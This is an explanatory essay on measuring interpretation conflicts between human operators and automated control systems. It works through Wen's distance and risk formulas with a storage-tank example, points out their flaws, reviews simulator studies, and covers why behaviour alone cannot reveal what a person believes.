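# Interpretation conflict between humans and AI, and why it is hard to measure

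## When a person and a machine read the same situation differently

An interpretation conflict arises when a person and an automated system take the same observations to mean different things. Such conflicts occur in cockpits, chemical plants and cars, and they matter because the person and the system may each act on their own interpretation and work against each other. An engineer can usually find the system's interpretation in a log or work it out from the program. The person's interpretation isn't recorded this way, so researchers have to infer it from what the person does, says when asked, looks at and writes down afterwards.

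Suppose the level gauge on a five-metre storage tank at an oil plant reads 4.5 metres and is rising. The reading goes to an operator at a screen and to a controller, the computer that opens and closes the inlet valve. The reading is rising faster than the pump can deliver oil, so the controller's program classes it as a sensor fault, ignores the gauge and leaves the valve open. The operator sees the same number and concludes that the tank is about to overflow. The controller and the operator have the same reading but explain it differently.

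The tank example is invented, but the situation is ordinary. Wen's (2023) doctoral thesis in process engineering, *Risk Identification and Assessment of Human-Machine Conflict*, describes the reverse case. An instrument measures correctly, an alarm goes off, and the controller acts on it, but the operator, who finds floods of alarms a nuisance, responds differently.

### Three kinds of conflict

*Alert of the Second Decision-maker* (Wen, 2023) defines human-AI conflict as a difference between the operator and the machine in how they observe, interpret or act on a variable. *A risk-based model for human-artificial intelligence conflict resolution in process systems* (Wen and Khan, 2024) uses the same three kinds of difference.

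In an observation conflict, the person and the machine have different readings of the same quantity. The thesis uses the example of a separator, a vessel that separates oil from gas. The operator reads the oil level from a tube gauge, while the controller gets it from a pressure transmitter. The two readings can diverge, for instance when sand in the crude oil fouls a sensor. Because no two instruments agree exactly, Wen ignores differences smaller than one standard deviation of the normal readings. For the separator, whose oil level should be half a metre, that is one centimetre.

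In an action conflict, the person and the machine issue different control actions. For example, the operator closes a valve and the controller reopens it. The thesis also requires that the controller have at least as much authority as the operator, since otherwise the operator overrides it. If the tank had a hand valve that the controller could not reopen, there would be no action conflict, but the disagreement about the gauge would remain.

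Interpretation conflict lies between the two. Wen splits the route from observation to action into two steps,

$$y = f_1(x), \qquad u = f_2(y),$$

where $x$ is the observation, $y$ the interpretation and $u$ the action. The root of an interpretation conflict is a difference in $f_1$: the same $x$ goes in on both sides and a different $y$ comes out. Wen then assumes that each interpretation usually goes with one action, and this is convenient, because it would let an observer work back from the valve to the belief. It is also doubtful. An operator who suspected a faulty gauge might shut the inlet anyway, to be safe.

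A conflict can develop along three paths. Typically, a difference in observation leads to a difference in interpretation, which leads to a difference in action. Wen interprets the Boeing 737 MAX crashes this way. A sensor gave wrong data about the angle at which the wing met the air, flight-control software known as MCAS pushed the nose down in response, and the pilots tried to bring it up again. In the tank example, the readings agree, but the interpretations differ, which leads to different actions. On the third path, one side directly provokes an action conflict. An operator who closes the wrong valve by mistake, or a saboteur who closes it on purpose, need not disagree with the controller about anything.

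In each case, the difference in interpretation affects what the person and the machine observe next. If the operator shuts the inlet and the gauge keeps climbing, that is some evidence for the sensor fault, but if the gauge levels off, the overfill looks more likely. An interpretation conflict may therefore last only seconds, and it has to be observed before the results of an action lead one side to change its interpretation.

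This definition is wider than some others. The thesis cites Castelfranchi's view, from computer engineering, that a conflict requires agents who have contradictory goals, know that their goals contradict, and have to choose. The tank case would not qualify, because the operator wants no spill and the engineers programmed the controller to prevent one, and the operator may not even know that the controller has discarded the reading. It is still a conflict under Wen's definition, which seems the better choice for safety because a disagreement that nobody has noticed is at least as dangerous as an open one.

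Wen also uses the term "AI" broadly. For Wen, any control system with a sensor, a controller and an actuator (the part that moves something, such as a valve motor) has the basic units of AI, because it can perceive, process and act. A household thermostat would qualify. Wen admits that "human-machine conflict" might be more accurate but prefers "AI" because it draws attention to what the machine perceives and decides. This definition may seem a stretch, but it is useful because it also covers autopilots. People have studied pilots' misunderstandings of autopilots for decades, while studies of conflict in process plants are few and recent. The autopilot research mainly helps explain how a person comes to misunderstand a machine and how a researcher can detect the misunderstanding. It is less useful for understanding the machine itself, because an autopilot follows rules that its engineers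 wrote down, and a large neural network does not.

### Modes, confusion and surprise

Most of the specialized terms in cockpit research build on the idea of a mode, a state of a system that determines how it behaves and how it treats the user's input. For example, a key that normally types a lowercase letter types a capital when Caps Lock is on.

Suppose the tank's controller has three modes. In automatic, it runs the inlet valve and closes it when the gauge reaches 4.8 metres. In manual, the valve follows the operator's commands. In hold, the valve stays where it is. The program switches from automatic to hold on its own whenever it classes a reading as a sensor fault, and the only sign is a small label on the screen that changes from AUTO to HOLD.

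Mode confusion means that the user is wrong about which mode the system is in or how a mode works. Here, one operator might miss the label and think the controller is still in automatic. Another might read the label correctly but take "hold" to mean that the controller is holding the level steady, when it is only holding the valve still. *Raising Awareness for Confusion* (Plum and Shi, 2025), a methodological paper on automated driving, follows earlier work by Kurpiers and colleagues in distinguishing awareness of what a car's modes do from awareness of which mode is active. Some researchers reserve "mode confusion" for people who understand the modes and mistake only the active one. The wider use is more practical, because both operators would watch the same valve with the same false confidence. *Modes in Supervisory Control Systems*, a paper in NASA's archive, lists three sources of confusion: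 misidentifying the current mode, misunderstanding its behaviour, and having trouble with prediction. An operator might understand all three modes and know which is active, yet still not foresee the switch to hold.

This kind of confusion is a belief, and when it leads someone to do the wrong thing, the mistake is usually called a mode error. For example, the operator enters a lower target level, expecting the valve to close, but nothing happens because the system is in hold mode.

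Automation surprise is the moment when a user notices that the system is doing something unexpected. In the tank example, it comes at 4.8 metres, when the valve should close and does not. Woods and Sarter (1998), in *Learning from Automation Surprises and "Going Sour" Accidents*, describe how it develops in airliners. A wrong input, or a mode change that the system made by itself, can open a gap between what the crew thinks the automation is set up to do and what it will actually do. The gap persists, sometimes for a good while, and the crew is surprised only when the aircraft does something they did not expect, such as flying through the altitude where it should have levelled off. Crews usually discover the gap from the aircraft's behaviour rather than from the displays, and by then they may have little time to recover.

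Woods and Sarter find that automation is most likely to surprise users when three conditions combine: it acts without an immediately preceding instruction, the user has gaps in their understanding of it, and it gives weak feedback about what it is doing and will do next. A hold mode that engages by itself and indicates this with one small word meets the first and third conditions, even if the operator has made no mistake.

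The operator who missed the label is confused but calm between the change of label and the 4.8-metre mark. The confusion might also end without surprise, if the operator glanced at the label and corrected the mistake. Surprise can also occur without confusion. Phantom braking, which Wen uses as an example, occurs when a driver-assistance system brakes for an obstacle that is not there. The driver may know which mode is active and what it does, and still get a fright. Wen tends to mention mode confusion and automation surprise together, as aviation's names for one phenomenon. Separating them is useful for measurement, because a count of surprises leaves out every confusion that nobody noticed and includes frights that involve no false belief about a mode.

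Mode confusion also differs from the disagreement in the original tank example. An operator can fully understand the controller, including that it went to hold because it classed the reading as a sensor fault, and still think the classification is wrong. That operator has an interpretation conflict with the controller about the oil, while the operator who missed the label has a mistaken belief about the controller. Wen's category covers both cases, but asking "What mode is it in?" detects the mistaken belief and may well miss the disagreement about the oil.

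Two further terms describe what the person brings to the situation. A mental model is a working picture of how a system behaves, used to predict what it will do. The operator who thought that "hold" meant a steady level already had a faulty one before this situation arose. Situation awareness concerns the present case. The engineer Mica Endsley divides it into perceiving what is going on, understanding it, and predicting what comes next. At the tank, this would mean seeing that the level is 4.5 metres and rising, interpreting that as an overfill, and expecting a spill within minutes. Wen uses "situation awareness conflict" as another name for interpretation conflict, but the two concepts only partly match. Situation awareness includes perception, and a difference in perception belongs under observation conflict. Situation awareness is also a matter of degree, measured against the facts, whereas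 two parties can be in conflict without either being right.

### Where the terms come from

Mode error is the oldest of these ideas. Plum and Shi trace the term to Donald Norman in 1980, and research in the following years dealt with things like text editors, where one key has several functions. However, a text editor mostly acts only in response to its user.

Aviation provided examples of machines that acted without waiting for a person. Wiener (1989), in *Human factors of advanced technology (glass cockpit) transport aircraft*, reported a three-year study of crews at two US airlines who flew the Boeing 757, then an advanced aircraft that automated much of the flying. The pilots were generally enthusiastic about the aircraft but had mixed feelings about how automation affected their workload, their errors and their ability to manage the flight. Wiener's short conference summary, *Human Factors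 of the High Technology Cockpit*, describes a shift from physical work, which an observer can see, to planning, choosing between alternatives and monitoring. Because this shift left observers with less to watch, it is a large part of why the person's side became hard to study.

David Woods and Nadine Sarter extended a list of pilots' questions that goes back to Wiener. It includes "What is it doing now?", "Why did it do this?" and "How did I get into this mode?" These paraphrase what pilots told the researchers, so they can't show how often anyone asked them, but each concerns the meaning of something the pilot could already see. Their 1995 work dealt with modes that change indirectly, when the system alters its behaviour because of its internal logic or the conditions it senses. Woods and Sarter cite "Automation Surprises", their 1997 handbook chapter with Charles Billings, for the term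 in its title.

### What makes the person's side hard to measure

Interpretation conflict is hard to measure because, as Wen writes, "the human cognition process is unknown". Wen discusses a proposal to translate everything into the process variable, which in the tank is the oil level, on the grounds that every conflict eventually shows up there. Wen concedes that this is debatable, since people do not observe, interpret and act in units of oil level. Another problem is that until somebody moves a valve, the level is the same whether or not the operator agrees with the controller.

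In a simulation, researchers can be certain that a misunderstanding is present because they create it themselves. In the last 500 seconds of the separator simulation, Wen left both instruments free of error and disturbed only what each side did with its reading, which makes this stretch a pure interpretation conflict. The simulated operator was a proportional controller, a rule that moves the valve further the further the level strays from its target. Wen created a "misunderstanding" by raising the strength of that response from 0.2 to 1. Researchers cannot look up such a setting in a human operator. Psychologists call a state like this, which researchers cannot observe directly and must infer from things they can observe, a latent variable. Plum and Shi treat awareness of driving modes as a latent variable, and know of no established standard method for measuring it.

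The problem is easier to study as three questions, because each needs different evidence. The first is what the person believes. The operator at the tank may suspect an overfill, a faulty gauge, or something odd that they can't identify. Asking is probably the surest way to find out, but the question may put an idea into the operator's head. The second is how strongly the person holds the belief. Actions may not reveal this, since an operator who leans slightly towards an overfill may press the same button at the same moment as one who is certain of it. The third is whether the belief is true. Someone can settle that by lowering a measuring tape into the tank, but the measurement doesn't show what the operator believes.

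The answers can combine in any way. With some types of gauge, a layer of foam on the oil gives a high reading, so the controller is wrong about the fault and the operator is wrong about the overfill. They could also agree on the fault while the tank overflowed, and there would be no conflict to detect. Wen counts everything between "confirmed correct" and "convinced wrong" as interpretation conflict. This merges the three questions, because it includes operators who hesitate over a correct belief as well as those who hesitate over a false one.

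## Measuring the conflict as a distance between two sets of probabilities

Wen treats each kind of conflict as a distance. The distance should be zero when the person and the machine agree, and it should grow as they disagree more. A computer could then recalculate it every second and warn the control room when it became too large. The distance is fairly easy to calculate for readings and valve positions, which are already numbers. For interpretations, somebody has to supply the person's numbers, and most of the difficulty comes from that step.

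### Readings and valve positions

For an observation conflict, Wen subtracts one reading from the other:

$$\mathrm{VOD} = x_A(t) - x_H(t).$$

VOD stands for "variable of observation difference", $x_A(t)$ is the machine's reading at time $t$, and $x_H(t)$ is the person's. If the tank's controller receives a reading of 4.5 metres and the operator reads 4.2 metres from a second gauge, the VOD is 0.3 metres.

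Wen then writes each reading as the normal value plus whatever has disturbed it. A sensor fault $f_S$ or a cyberattack $f_C$ can disturb the machine's reading, while a human error $f_H$ or an act of sabotage $f_I$ can disturb the person's. The normal value cancels in the subtraction, which leaves

$$\mathrm{VOD} = f_S(t) + f_C(t) - f_H(t) - f_I(t).$$

The minus signs matter because errors on the two sides can also cancel. If both gauges read 0.3 metres too high, the VOD is zero and nobody gets a warning.

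To compare several quantities, Wen squares the differences, adds them up and takes the square root, which gives the straight-line distance. The result depends on the units. A difference in level counts as 0.3 in metres and 30 in centimetres, so an engineer would have to put differences in level and temperature on a common scale before combining them.

The action difference is calculated the same way, with control actions in place of readings. If the controller leaves the tank's inlet valve fully open and the operator wants it shut, the difference is 100 percentage points. But operators spend most of a shift doing nothing, so there is often no human action to subtract. In the thesis, Wen assumes that while the level stays in its normal range, an idle operator's action is the same as at the start of the idle period. This is reasonable for an operator who is watching and content, but the assumption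 also applies to one who isn't watching.

### From a choice of category to a set of probabilities

Wen borrows from image recognition to describe interpretations. A neural network that classifies images calculates a score for each category, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities, which are positive and add up to one. The network's answer is then a one-hot vector, a list with a 1 for the chosen category and a 0 everywhere else.

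In the tank example, let the categories be sensor fault, overfill and normal, in that order. The controller's answer is (1, 0, 0) and the operator's is (0, 1, 0). Wen subtracts them to get the "variable of interpretation difference", or VID:

$$\mathrm{VID} = y_A - y_H = (1, -1, 0).$$

If every entry is zero, there is no interpretation conflict, and otherwise there is one. This gives a yes or a no, but it can't distinguish an operator who leans slightly towards an overfill from one who is sure of it. Wen therefore proposes a finer measure, the cross-entropy between the probabilities behind the two answers:

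$$d = -\sum_i P_A(i)\,\ln P_H(i).$$

Here $P_A(i)$ is the probability that the machine assigns to category $i$, and $P_H(i)$ is the person's. Cross-entropy grows as one set of probabilities predicts the other less well. Engineers normally use it in training to score a network's predictions against the right answers.

The tank's original controller only followed a rule, so suppose that engineers replace it with a classifier. For the reading of 4.5 metres and rising, the classifier gives probabilities of 0.7 for a sensor fault, 0.2 for an overfill and 0.1 for normal. Suppose also that the operator's probabilities are 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1. Then

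$$d = -(0.7\ln 0.1 + 0.2\ln 0.8 + 0.1\ln 0.1) \approx 1.89.$$

The unit is the nat, which is used with natural logarithms. Most of the total, 1.61, comes from the first term, because the machine assigns a high probability to a sensor fault and the operator assigns it a probability of only 0.1.

With the operator's probabilities first and the machine's second, the result is 1.55. Unlike an ordinary distance, cross-entropy depends on the order. That would be tolerable if everyone used the same order. A worse problem is that cross-entropy usually isn't zero when the two agree. If the operator's probabilities exactly match the machine's, it is 0.80, because it includes the machine's own uncertainty as well as the disagreement. It reaches zero only when both parties are certain of the same category.

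A real disagreement can therefore score lower than an agreement. Suppose both parties have ruled out "normal", and the machine assigns 0.6 to a sensor fault and 0.4 to an overfill, while the operator assigns the reverse. They would choose different categories, yet their cross-entropy is 0.75, less than the 0.80 for two parties with identical beliefs.

A standard alternative, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, avoids this. It averages the two sets of probabilities to get a third set, $M$, and asks how much more uncertain $M$ is than the two originals are on average:

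$$\mathrm{JS} = H(M) - \tfrac{1}{2}\big(H(P_A) + H(P_H)\big), \qquad H(P) = -\sum_i P(i)\ln P(i).$$

In the tank example, $M$ is (0.4, 0.5, 0.1) and the divergence is about 0.22. The divergence is the same in both directions, is zero whenever the two parties hold the same probabilities, and never exceeds $\ln 2$, or about 0.69.

| Machine's probabilities | Operator's probabilities | Cross-entropy, machine first | Jensen–Shannon |
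|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7, 0.2, 0.1 | 0.1, 0.8, 0.1 | 1.89 | 0.22 |
| 0.7, 0.2, 0.1 | 0.7, 0.2, 0.1 | 0.80 | 0 |
| 0.6, 0.4, 0 | 0.4, 0.6, 0 | 0.75 | 0.02 |
| 0.7, 0.2, 0.1 | 0, 1, 0 | infinite | 0.42 |

The last row matters because Wen says people may go to an answer "directly and immediately", so a one-hot vector can represent a person's probabilities as well as the final choice. An operator who settles on an overfill then gives a sensor fault a probability of zero. The logarithm of zero is minus infinity, so the cross-entropy is infinite if the machine gives a sensor fault any nonzero probability, however small. Reversing the order gives a finite answer, 1.61, but this depends only on the 0.2 that the machine gave to an overfill.

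Wen's thesis puts the largest possible distance, between a machine and a person who give different interpretations with complete confidence, at 36.04 for a list with one possible explanation. The true value is infinite. The number 36.04 is the natural logarithm of $2^{52}$, and $2^{-52}$ is a standard limit of precision in computer arithmetic, so the software apparently replaced zero with $2^{-52}$. Wen's maximum falls to 18.02 for two explanations, 12.01 for three and 0.36 for a hundred, as it would if the software divided the total by the number of explanations. Complete disagreement therefore appears smaller when the list is longer.

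### Problems that a better formula would not solve

Jensen–Shannon divergence fixes the arithmetic problem, but it still requires both parties to use the same list of categories. An operator at the tank might suspect that foam on the oil is causing a high reading. This is neither an overfill nor quite a sensor fault, because the gauge may be working perfectly. If the researcher classifies it as a "sensor fault", the operator and the machine appear to agree, even though the operator would check for foam and the machine would have the gauge replaced.

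Splitting an item on the list changes the cross-entropy even if neither party changes its mind. Suppose an engineer splits "sensor fault" into "stuck gauge" and "drifting gauge", and both parties divide their probability for a fault equally between the two. The cross-entropy rises from 1.89 to 2.37, while the Jensen–Shannon divergence stays at 0.22.

Neither formula has a term for the tank's actual state, so two parties who share a false belief to the same degree get a divergence of zero. An alarm based on disagreement alone would stay silent, and a shared mistake is quite possible if both rely on the same gauge. Wen writes that there should be no interpretation conflict once the AI's interpretation is confirmed to be accurate, but the formulas leave this condition out.

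The biggest difficulty is obtaining the operator's probabilities. Wen illustrates the method by comparing how a person and an AI recognise a picture of a helmet, and notes that the numbers are assumed. The operator's 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1 at the tank are also invented. Researchers could ask the operator for probabilities or estimate them from many people's labels, but the result depends heavily on the values they use. If the operator's true probabilities were 0.3, 0.6 and 0.1, the operator would still consider an overfill most likely and might well press the same button, but the Jensen–Shannon divergence would be 0.09 instead of 0.22.

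Wen concedes that translating everything into the process variable, such as the oil level, is debatable. Wen also describes human decision-making as "still a black box" and expects researchers to have trouble agreeing on how to quantify it. The proposal is perhaps best read as specifying what a measuring instrument would have to deliver, without providing one.

### From distance to risk

Wen's next step is to convert the distance into a risk. As is usual in safety engineering, the risk $R$ is a probability times a severity:

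$$R = P \times S, \qquad S = e^d - 1.$$

The severity is zero when the distance is zero, and it rises at an increasing rate as the distance grows. For the tank, a distance of 1.89 gives a severity of about 5.6. Putting the operator's probabilities first would give 3.7. The two parties who agree completely would have a severity of 1.2.

This severity depends only on how far apart the two parties are. A disagreement over a tank of drinking water would score the same as an equal disagreement over a tank of petrol. In ordinary risk analysis, probability and severity carry different information, so an engineer can tell a frequent nuisance from a rare disaster. In Wen's formula both come from the same $d$, so their product can't be used to tell these cases apart.

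For the probability, Wen uses the inverse of the beta distribution, a flexible curve whose shape depends on two parameters, $\alpha$ and $\beta$. The introductory paper prints the formula as

$$P = \mathrm{BETA.INV}(P, \alpha, \beta),$$

with $P$ on both sides. The distance appears only in the conditions that say when the formula applies, so nobody could calculate a probability from it. This is probably a slip, because in the thesis Wen has $d/d_{\max}$ in place of the second $P$, where $d_{\max}$ is the largest possible distance.

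The corrected formula has its own problem. Wen supposes, without giving a reason, that $\alpha$ is 20 and $\beta$ is 1. With those values it reduces to a twentieth root:

$$P = \left(\frac{d}{d_{\max}}\right)^{1/20}.$$

A twentieth root turns very small numbers into large ones, so a distance of one millionth of the maximum already gives a probability of about 0.5. The conflict at the tank has a conflict probability of 0.86, and complete agreement with the machine's probabilities has one of 0.83. The thesis treats any risk of 0.5 or more as alarming, so even an operator who agreed exactly with the machine would set off the conflict alarm.

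Wen also uses different severity formulas in different chapters of the thesis. One chapter calculates severity from the conflict probability, another from the square of a difference in coolant temperature, and a third from a pair of curves. The resulting risks are on different scales, with a maximum of 1 in one chapter and a reported value of 425 in another. Wen doesn't fit any of these formulas to accident records, so the risk values can be used to rank moments within one simulation but don't measure how likely an accident is or how bad it would be.

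### What the simulations tested

Wen, Faisal Khan and colleagues published three studies of this kind in 2022 and 2023, and versions of all three appear in the thesis. The 2022 study simulated the oil and gas separator for 3,000 seconds and introduced three faults. In the first, sand fouled the controller's level sensor, the operator flushed the sensor, and the conflict ended without anyone touching the valve. In the second, the controller and the operator worked against each other until the operator reset the faulty instrument.

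During the third fault, from 2,060 seconds on, the controller read the oil level as rising and closed the valve, while the operator read it as falling and opened the valve. Wen calculated a risk of 0.09 at 2,030 seconds, 0.50 at 2,060 and 0.77 at 2,080. The valve broke at 2,500 seconds, and the tank overflowed 20 seconds later. Wen concludes that a conflict can become dangerous before the operator has time to respond effectively. The simulation illustrates how that could happen, but it is weak evidence that it does, because Wen modelled the operator as a proportional controller and wrote the suspicion about the sand into the scenario.

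The second study examined cyberattacks on a chemical reactor whose controller kept a concentration steady by adjusting the coolant temperature. Wen assumed that the operator would observe and do exactly what the controller would have observed and done without an attack. Under this assumption, any difference between the operator's action and the controller's is due to the attack. Wen calculated the risk for a case in which a hacker fed false commands to the coolant control starting at 200 seconds. The conflict probability reached 0.50 at 257 seconds and 0.97 at 500 seconds.

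Wen suggests that starting to treat the problem as an attack and disconnecting the network would be aggressive at 257 seconds and more reasonable at 458 seconds. This treats the probability of a conflict as the probability that an attack caused it, but a badly stuck valve could also produce a large gap between the two sets of probabilities.

The third study, on interpretation conflict, returned to the separator and added disturbances one after another. The risk stayed below 0.5 with small measurement errors, first in the sensor's readings and then in the operator's. A sensor fault at 1,501 seconds raised it sharply, and a logic error in the controller at 2,001 seconds raised it further. In this one simulation, the alarm distinguished ordinary noise from the faults that Wen had planted. Wen describes the period with the sensor fault as an automation surprise, but it is less clear what the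 alarm had to do with anyone's interpretation, because the simulation involved no real people.

The calculation for 2,001 seconds represents very little of how a person interprets a situation. The controller's interpretation was the strength of its response to the oil level, and Wen calculated how probable that setting was. Neither simulated party chose between explanations such as "sensor fault" and "overfill". The machine's vector has one nonzero entry, 0.000064, and the operator's also has one, 0.00014. Neither vector adds up to one, so they aren't complete sets of probabilities. Wen reports a distance of 0.000023, a conflict probability of 0.62, a severity of 2.46 and a risk of 1.52.

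That distance equals the machine's 0.000064 multiplied by the maximum distance of 0.36. The calculation would give this result if the two non-zero entries were in different places and the software replaced the operator's zero with its smallest number. In that case, the operator's 0.00014 had no effect on the answer. An alarm at 2,001 seconds would then have been triggered by the controller's faulty logic, which an engineer could have found by examining the controller.

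A later chapter of the thesis simulates three cyberattacks on the separator, including one modelled on Stuxnet, the malware that damaged centrifuges while showing operators normal readings. When the simulated separator was fed false readings in the same way, the interpretation risk was again about 1.52. A 2024 paper by Wen and Khan models how such conflicts might be resolved, using strategies adapted from those people use with one another, and applies the model to the same two-phase separator. Its abstract mentions no human participants. The simulations in the thesis did not measure any real operator's interpretation, and Wen recommends empirical studies in several industries as a next step.

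### Measurements of real people

Other groups have measured conflict with people at the controls, though they measured a difference in action. Abbas, Amazu and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing State of Operators and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support*, had 47 participants run a simulated formaldehyde plant through three scenarios of 15 to 18 minutes each. About half had an AI system that recommended actions, including specific values for the controls. For this group, the researchers calculated the average gap between the value the AI suggested and the value the participant used.

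Participants with larger gaps tended to take longer to bring the plant back to normal and to score lower on situation awareness, which the researchers assessed with questions about monitoring, planning and intervention. This goes further than the separator simulations, because the gap was measured in real people and correlated with other measurements of them. The correlation doesn't show that the gap caused the slower recovery, since a person who was losing track of the plant might both ignore good advice and recover slowly.

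Abbas and colleagues treated the AI's suggestion as ideal for the current state of the plant, so they counted any departure from it as the participant's error. Wen's action difference doesn't depend on that assumption. The gap also doesn't show why a participant departed from the advice. One participant might have disagreed with the AI about what was wrong with the plant, while another agreed but mistyped the number. The situation awareness score can't separate these cases because it is an average across the three topics. It doesn't record which explanation the participant chose, so there is no choice to compare with the AI's.

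The most direct physical measure of conflict comes from a driving simulator study, *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (George, Suryana and colleagues, 2026). In every automated trial, the partly automated car steered towards a motorcyclist without warning, and the driver had to intervene. The steering wheel recorded the turning force, or torque, from each of the 24 drivers and from the automation. When the two torques were in opposite directions and both exceeded a small threshold, the researchers multiplied them to measure the conflict.

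After each trial, the drivers rated from 1 to 10 how well they felt the car had understood their intentions. They tended to give lower ratings when there was more conflict at the wheel, with a slope of −0.34 (p = 0.001) in a model that also accounted for the control mode and other aspects of the driving. But the drivers were all 23 to 36 years old and came from one university's community, and George and colleagues treat the results as preliminary evidence for their method.

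The rating also doesn't measure the driver's side of an interpretation conflict. The car was following a path that the researchers had recorded in advance, so it had no understanding of the driver's intentions, and the ratings describe only the driver's impression. A driver who pulled the wheel away from the motorcyclist may have thought that the car hadn't detected the motorcyclist, or that it had but was passing too close, and the torque could be the same in both cases.

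## Why behaviour alone does not settle what a person believes

Wen attributes the difficulty of measuring a person's interpretation to how little is known about human cognition, but this combines two problems. Some of the difficulty comes from gaps in the science. Psychologists can't yet say exactly how long a given operator will go without checking a small label such as HOLD, or how much ten false alarms weaken the response to the eleventh, but they might find out with better experiments.

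The same behaviour fits several different beliefs, so it can't show which one the person holds. This problem is called underdetermination. Recording more behaviour of the same kind doesn't help, because the new recordings fit the same beliefs as the old ones. A researcher has to add something else, such as a different kind of evidence or an assumption about the person.

### An operator who does nothing

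Suppose the tank's gauge again reads 4.5 metres and is rising, and the operator has a button that shuts the tank down. A shutdown costs $C$ in lost production, and an overflow costs $L$. Let $q$ be the probability that the operator gives to an overfill that will spill oil unless somebody presses the button. Carrying on has an expected cost of $qL$, so an operator who wants the lowest expected cost presses the button when

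$$qL > C, \qquad \text{that is, when} \qquad q > \frac{C}{L}.$$

The operator doesn't press it. If the operator thinks a shutdown costs \$10,000 and an overflow \$100,000, then $C/L$ is 0.1 and the operator believes the probability of an overfill is under 10%. If the operator thinks an overflow costs only \$20,000, then $C/L$ is 0.5 and that probability may be almost 50%. The classifier in the earlier example gave an overfill a probability of 0.2, so the operator's inaction doesn't show whether the operator considers an overfill more or less likely than the classifier's estimate.

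Watching for longer would not settle this. Suppose the logs of a hundred shifts show that the operator always shuts the tank down when the gauge passes 4.7 metres. The operator's belief crosses the threshold at that level, but the logs don't show what the threshold is. An operator who gives an overflow a 10% chance at 4.7 metres and considers it ten times as bad as a shutdown could produce the same logs as one who gives it a 50% chance and considers it twice as bad.

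People are also inconsistent, so researchers often assume that a person chooses the better option more often as the difference in cost grows. In a common version of this assumption, the chance of a shutdown is

$$P(\text{shutdown}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta(qL - C)}},$$

where a larger $\beta$ means a more consistent person. Let $C$ be 10 and $L$ be 100, in thousands of dollars, and suppose that the operator shuts the tank down in 27% of identical situations. A belief of 5% fits this if $\beta$ is 0.2, and a belief of 9% fits it equally well if $\beta$ is 1. Thousands of further observations would make the 27% more exact without favouring either belief.

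Changing the stakes helps a researcher infer what a person believes. In a simulator, a researcher could deduct 100 points for an overflow and vary the deduction for a shutdown. A participant who would accept losing 20 points for a shutdown but not 30 puts the probability of an overflow between 0.2 and 0.3. This works only if the participant cares only about the points and holds the same belief throughout. A working operator may also care about being blamed for a false alarm, which the company's accounts don't record.

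An operator may also fail to act for reasons that cannot be inferred from $C/L$. One operator might accept that the level is high but think the controller is in automatic and will close the valve at 4.8 metres. Another might be looking at a different screen and have no belief about the tank.

### Inferring what someone wants and how they choose

In the shutdown example, we don't know what the operator believes or what the operator thinks is at stake. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) proves a more general result about separating such unknowns in inverse reinforcement learning, a method for programming computers to infer what people want from what they do.

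They describe a person with a reward function $R$, which scores each action in each situation, and a planner $g$, which turns the reward function into behaviour. The planner includes all the person's reasoning, biases and false beliefs. The computer can observe only the policy $\pi$, which is what the person does in every situation:

$$g(R) = \pi.$$

For any reward function, some planner produces the observed policy $\pi$. One such planner ignores the reward function and always outputs $\pi$. This is true even if the computer already knows everything the person would ever do, so further observation can't help.

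Scientists often deal with a surplus of explanations by preferring the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity as the length of the shortest computer program that produces the explanation, and they show that this doesn't solve the problem. Let $-g$ be the planner that treats every reward function as its opposite, so that $(-g)(R) = g(-R)$. Then

$$(-g)(-R) = g(R) = \pi.$$

The behaviour of an operator who dislikes spills and is fairly good at preventing them also fits an operator who loves spills and is very bad at causing them. Written as a program, the second description is hardly longer than the first. Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that a realistic description of a person is probably longer than some absurd ones, because it has to state how strong each bias is. Their whole argument depends on which programming languages count as reasonable.

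Researchers can get around this problem by assuming something about what people want or how well they choose, which Armstrong and Mindermann call a normative assumption. People often agree about one another's motives, so they presumably share such assumptions. Armstrong and Mindermann consider one approach promising, which first assumes that people are rational apart from random errors and then adjusts this model of how people choose to fit their systematic mistakes.

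A researcher can safely assume that the operator at the tank doesn't want a spill, but a sensible operator could still hold either a 5% belief or a 45% belief. To tell which, the researcher must make the more specific assumption that the operator's estimate of the costs is known, and that estimate may differ from the company's.

### Different mental models, the same predictions

Psychologists faced a similar problem in the 1970s, when they disagreed about whether people store mental images as something like pictures or as propositions, which are abstract statements that can be true or false. Anderson (1978), in *The Status of Arguments Concerning Representations for Mental Imagery*, argued that behaviour could not settle the question, because a change in the assumed mental process can offset a change in the assumed representation.

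Anderson's main example is an experiment by Lynn Cooper and Roger Shepard, in which people saw a tilted letter and decided whether it was normal or a mirror image. In the picture theory, a person stores the letter as a grid of filled and empty squares, rotates the grid in small steps until the letter is upright, and compares it with a grid from memory. In the propositional theory, the person stores a list of statements about lines, lengths and angles, and changes the number for the letter's tilt in equally small steps. Both theories can predict the same answers and response times.

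The general proof is short. Let $E$ turn what a person sees into a mental state, let $T$ transform that state, and let $D$ turn the result into a response. Suppose that $f$ translates every state of this theory into a state of a rival theory, and that $f^{-1}$ translates it back. The rival theory can then use

$$E^* = f E, \qquad T^* = f T f^{-1}, \qquad D^* = D f^{-1},$$

and the translations cancel:

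$$D^* T^* E^* = D f^{-1} f T f^{-1} f E = D T E.$$

The two theories therefore predict the same response to every stimulus. For the reaction times to match as well, each step in the rival theory must take as long as the corresponding step in the original. Anderson admits that this may mean assuming very fast translation, although a simpler process often gives the same result.

Hayes-Roth (1978), in *Distinguishing theories of representation*, replied that the theorem does not support Anderson's conclusions. One objection was to the assumption that a reversible translation connects the states of competing theories. Another was to the idea that a propositional model is as credible as an image model merely because it can account for the same data. The first objection matters because a translation that loses information can't be reversed. If an operator remembers the level in centimetres under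 one theory but only as "high" or "normal" under another, a researcher can distinguish the theories by asking the operator for the level in centimetres.

Anderson had made an exception for decisive physiological data. Brain scans later showed activity in visual areas of the cortex while people imagined objects, and large and small images activated different places. Such findings provide evidence about the form of mental images that reaction times alone could not.

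Anderson's result is less damaging for interpretation conflict than it first appears. Whether the operator pictures the tank or thinks about it in words makes little difference to safety if both lead to the same expectations. An operator who believes "hold" keeps the oil level steady has different expectations from one who believes it keeps the valve still, and a researcher can create a situation in which those expectations lead to different actions. Until that situation arises, the two operators may behave identically.

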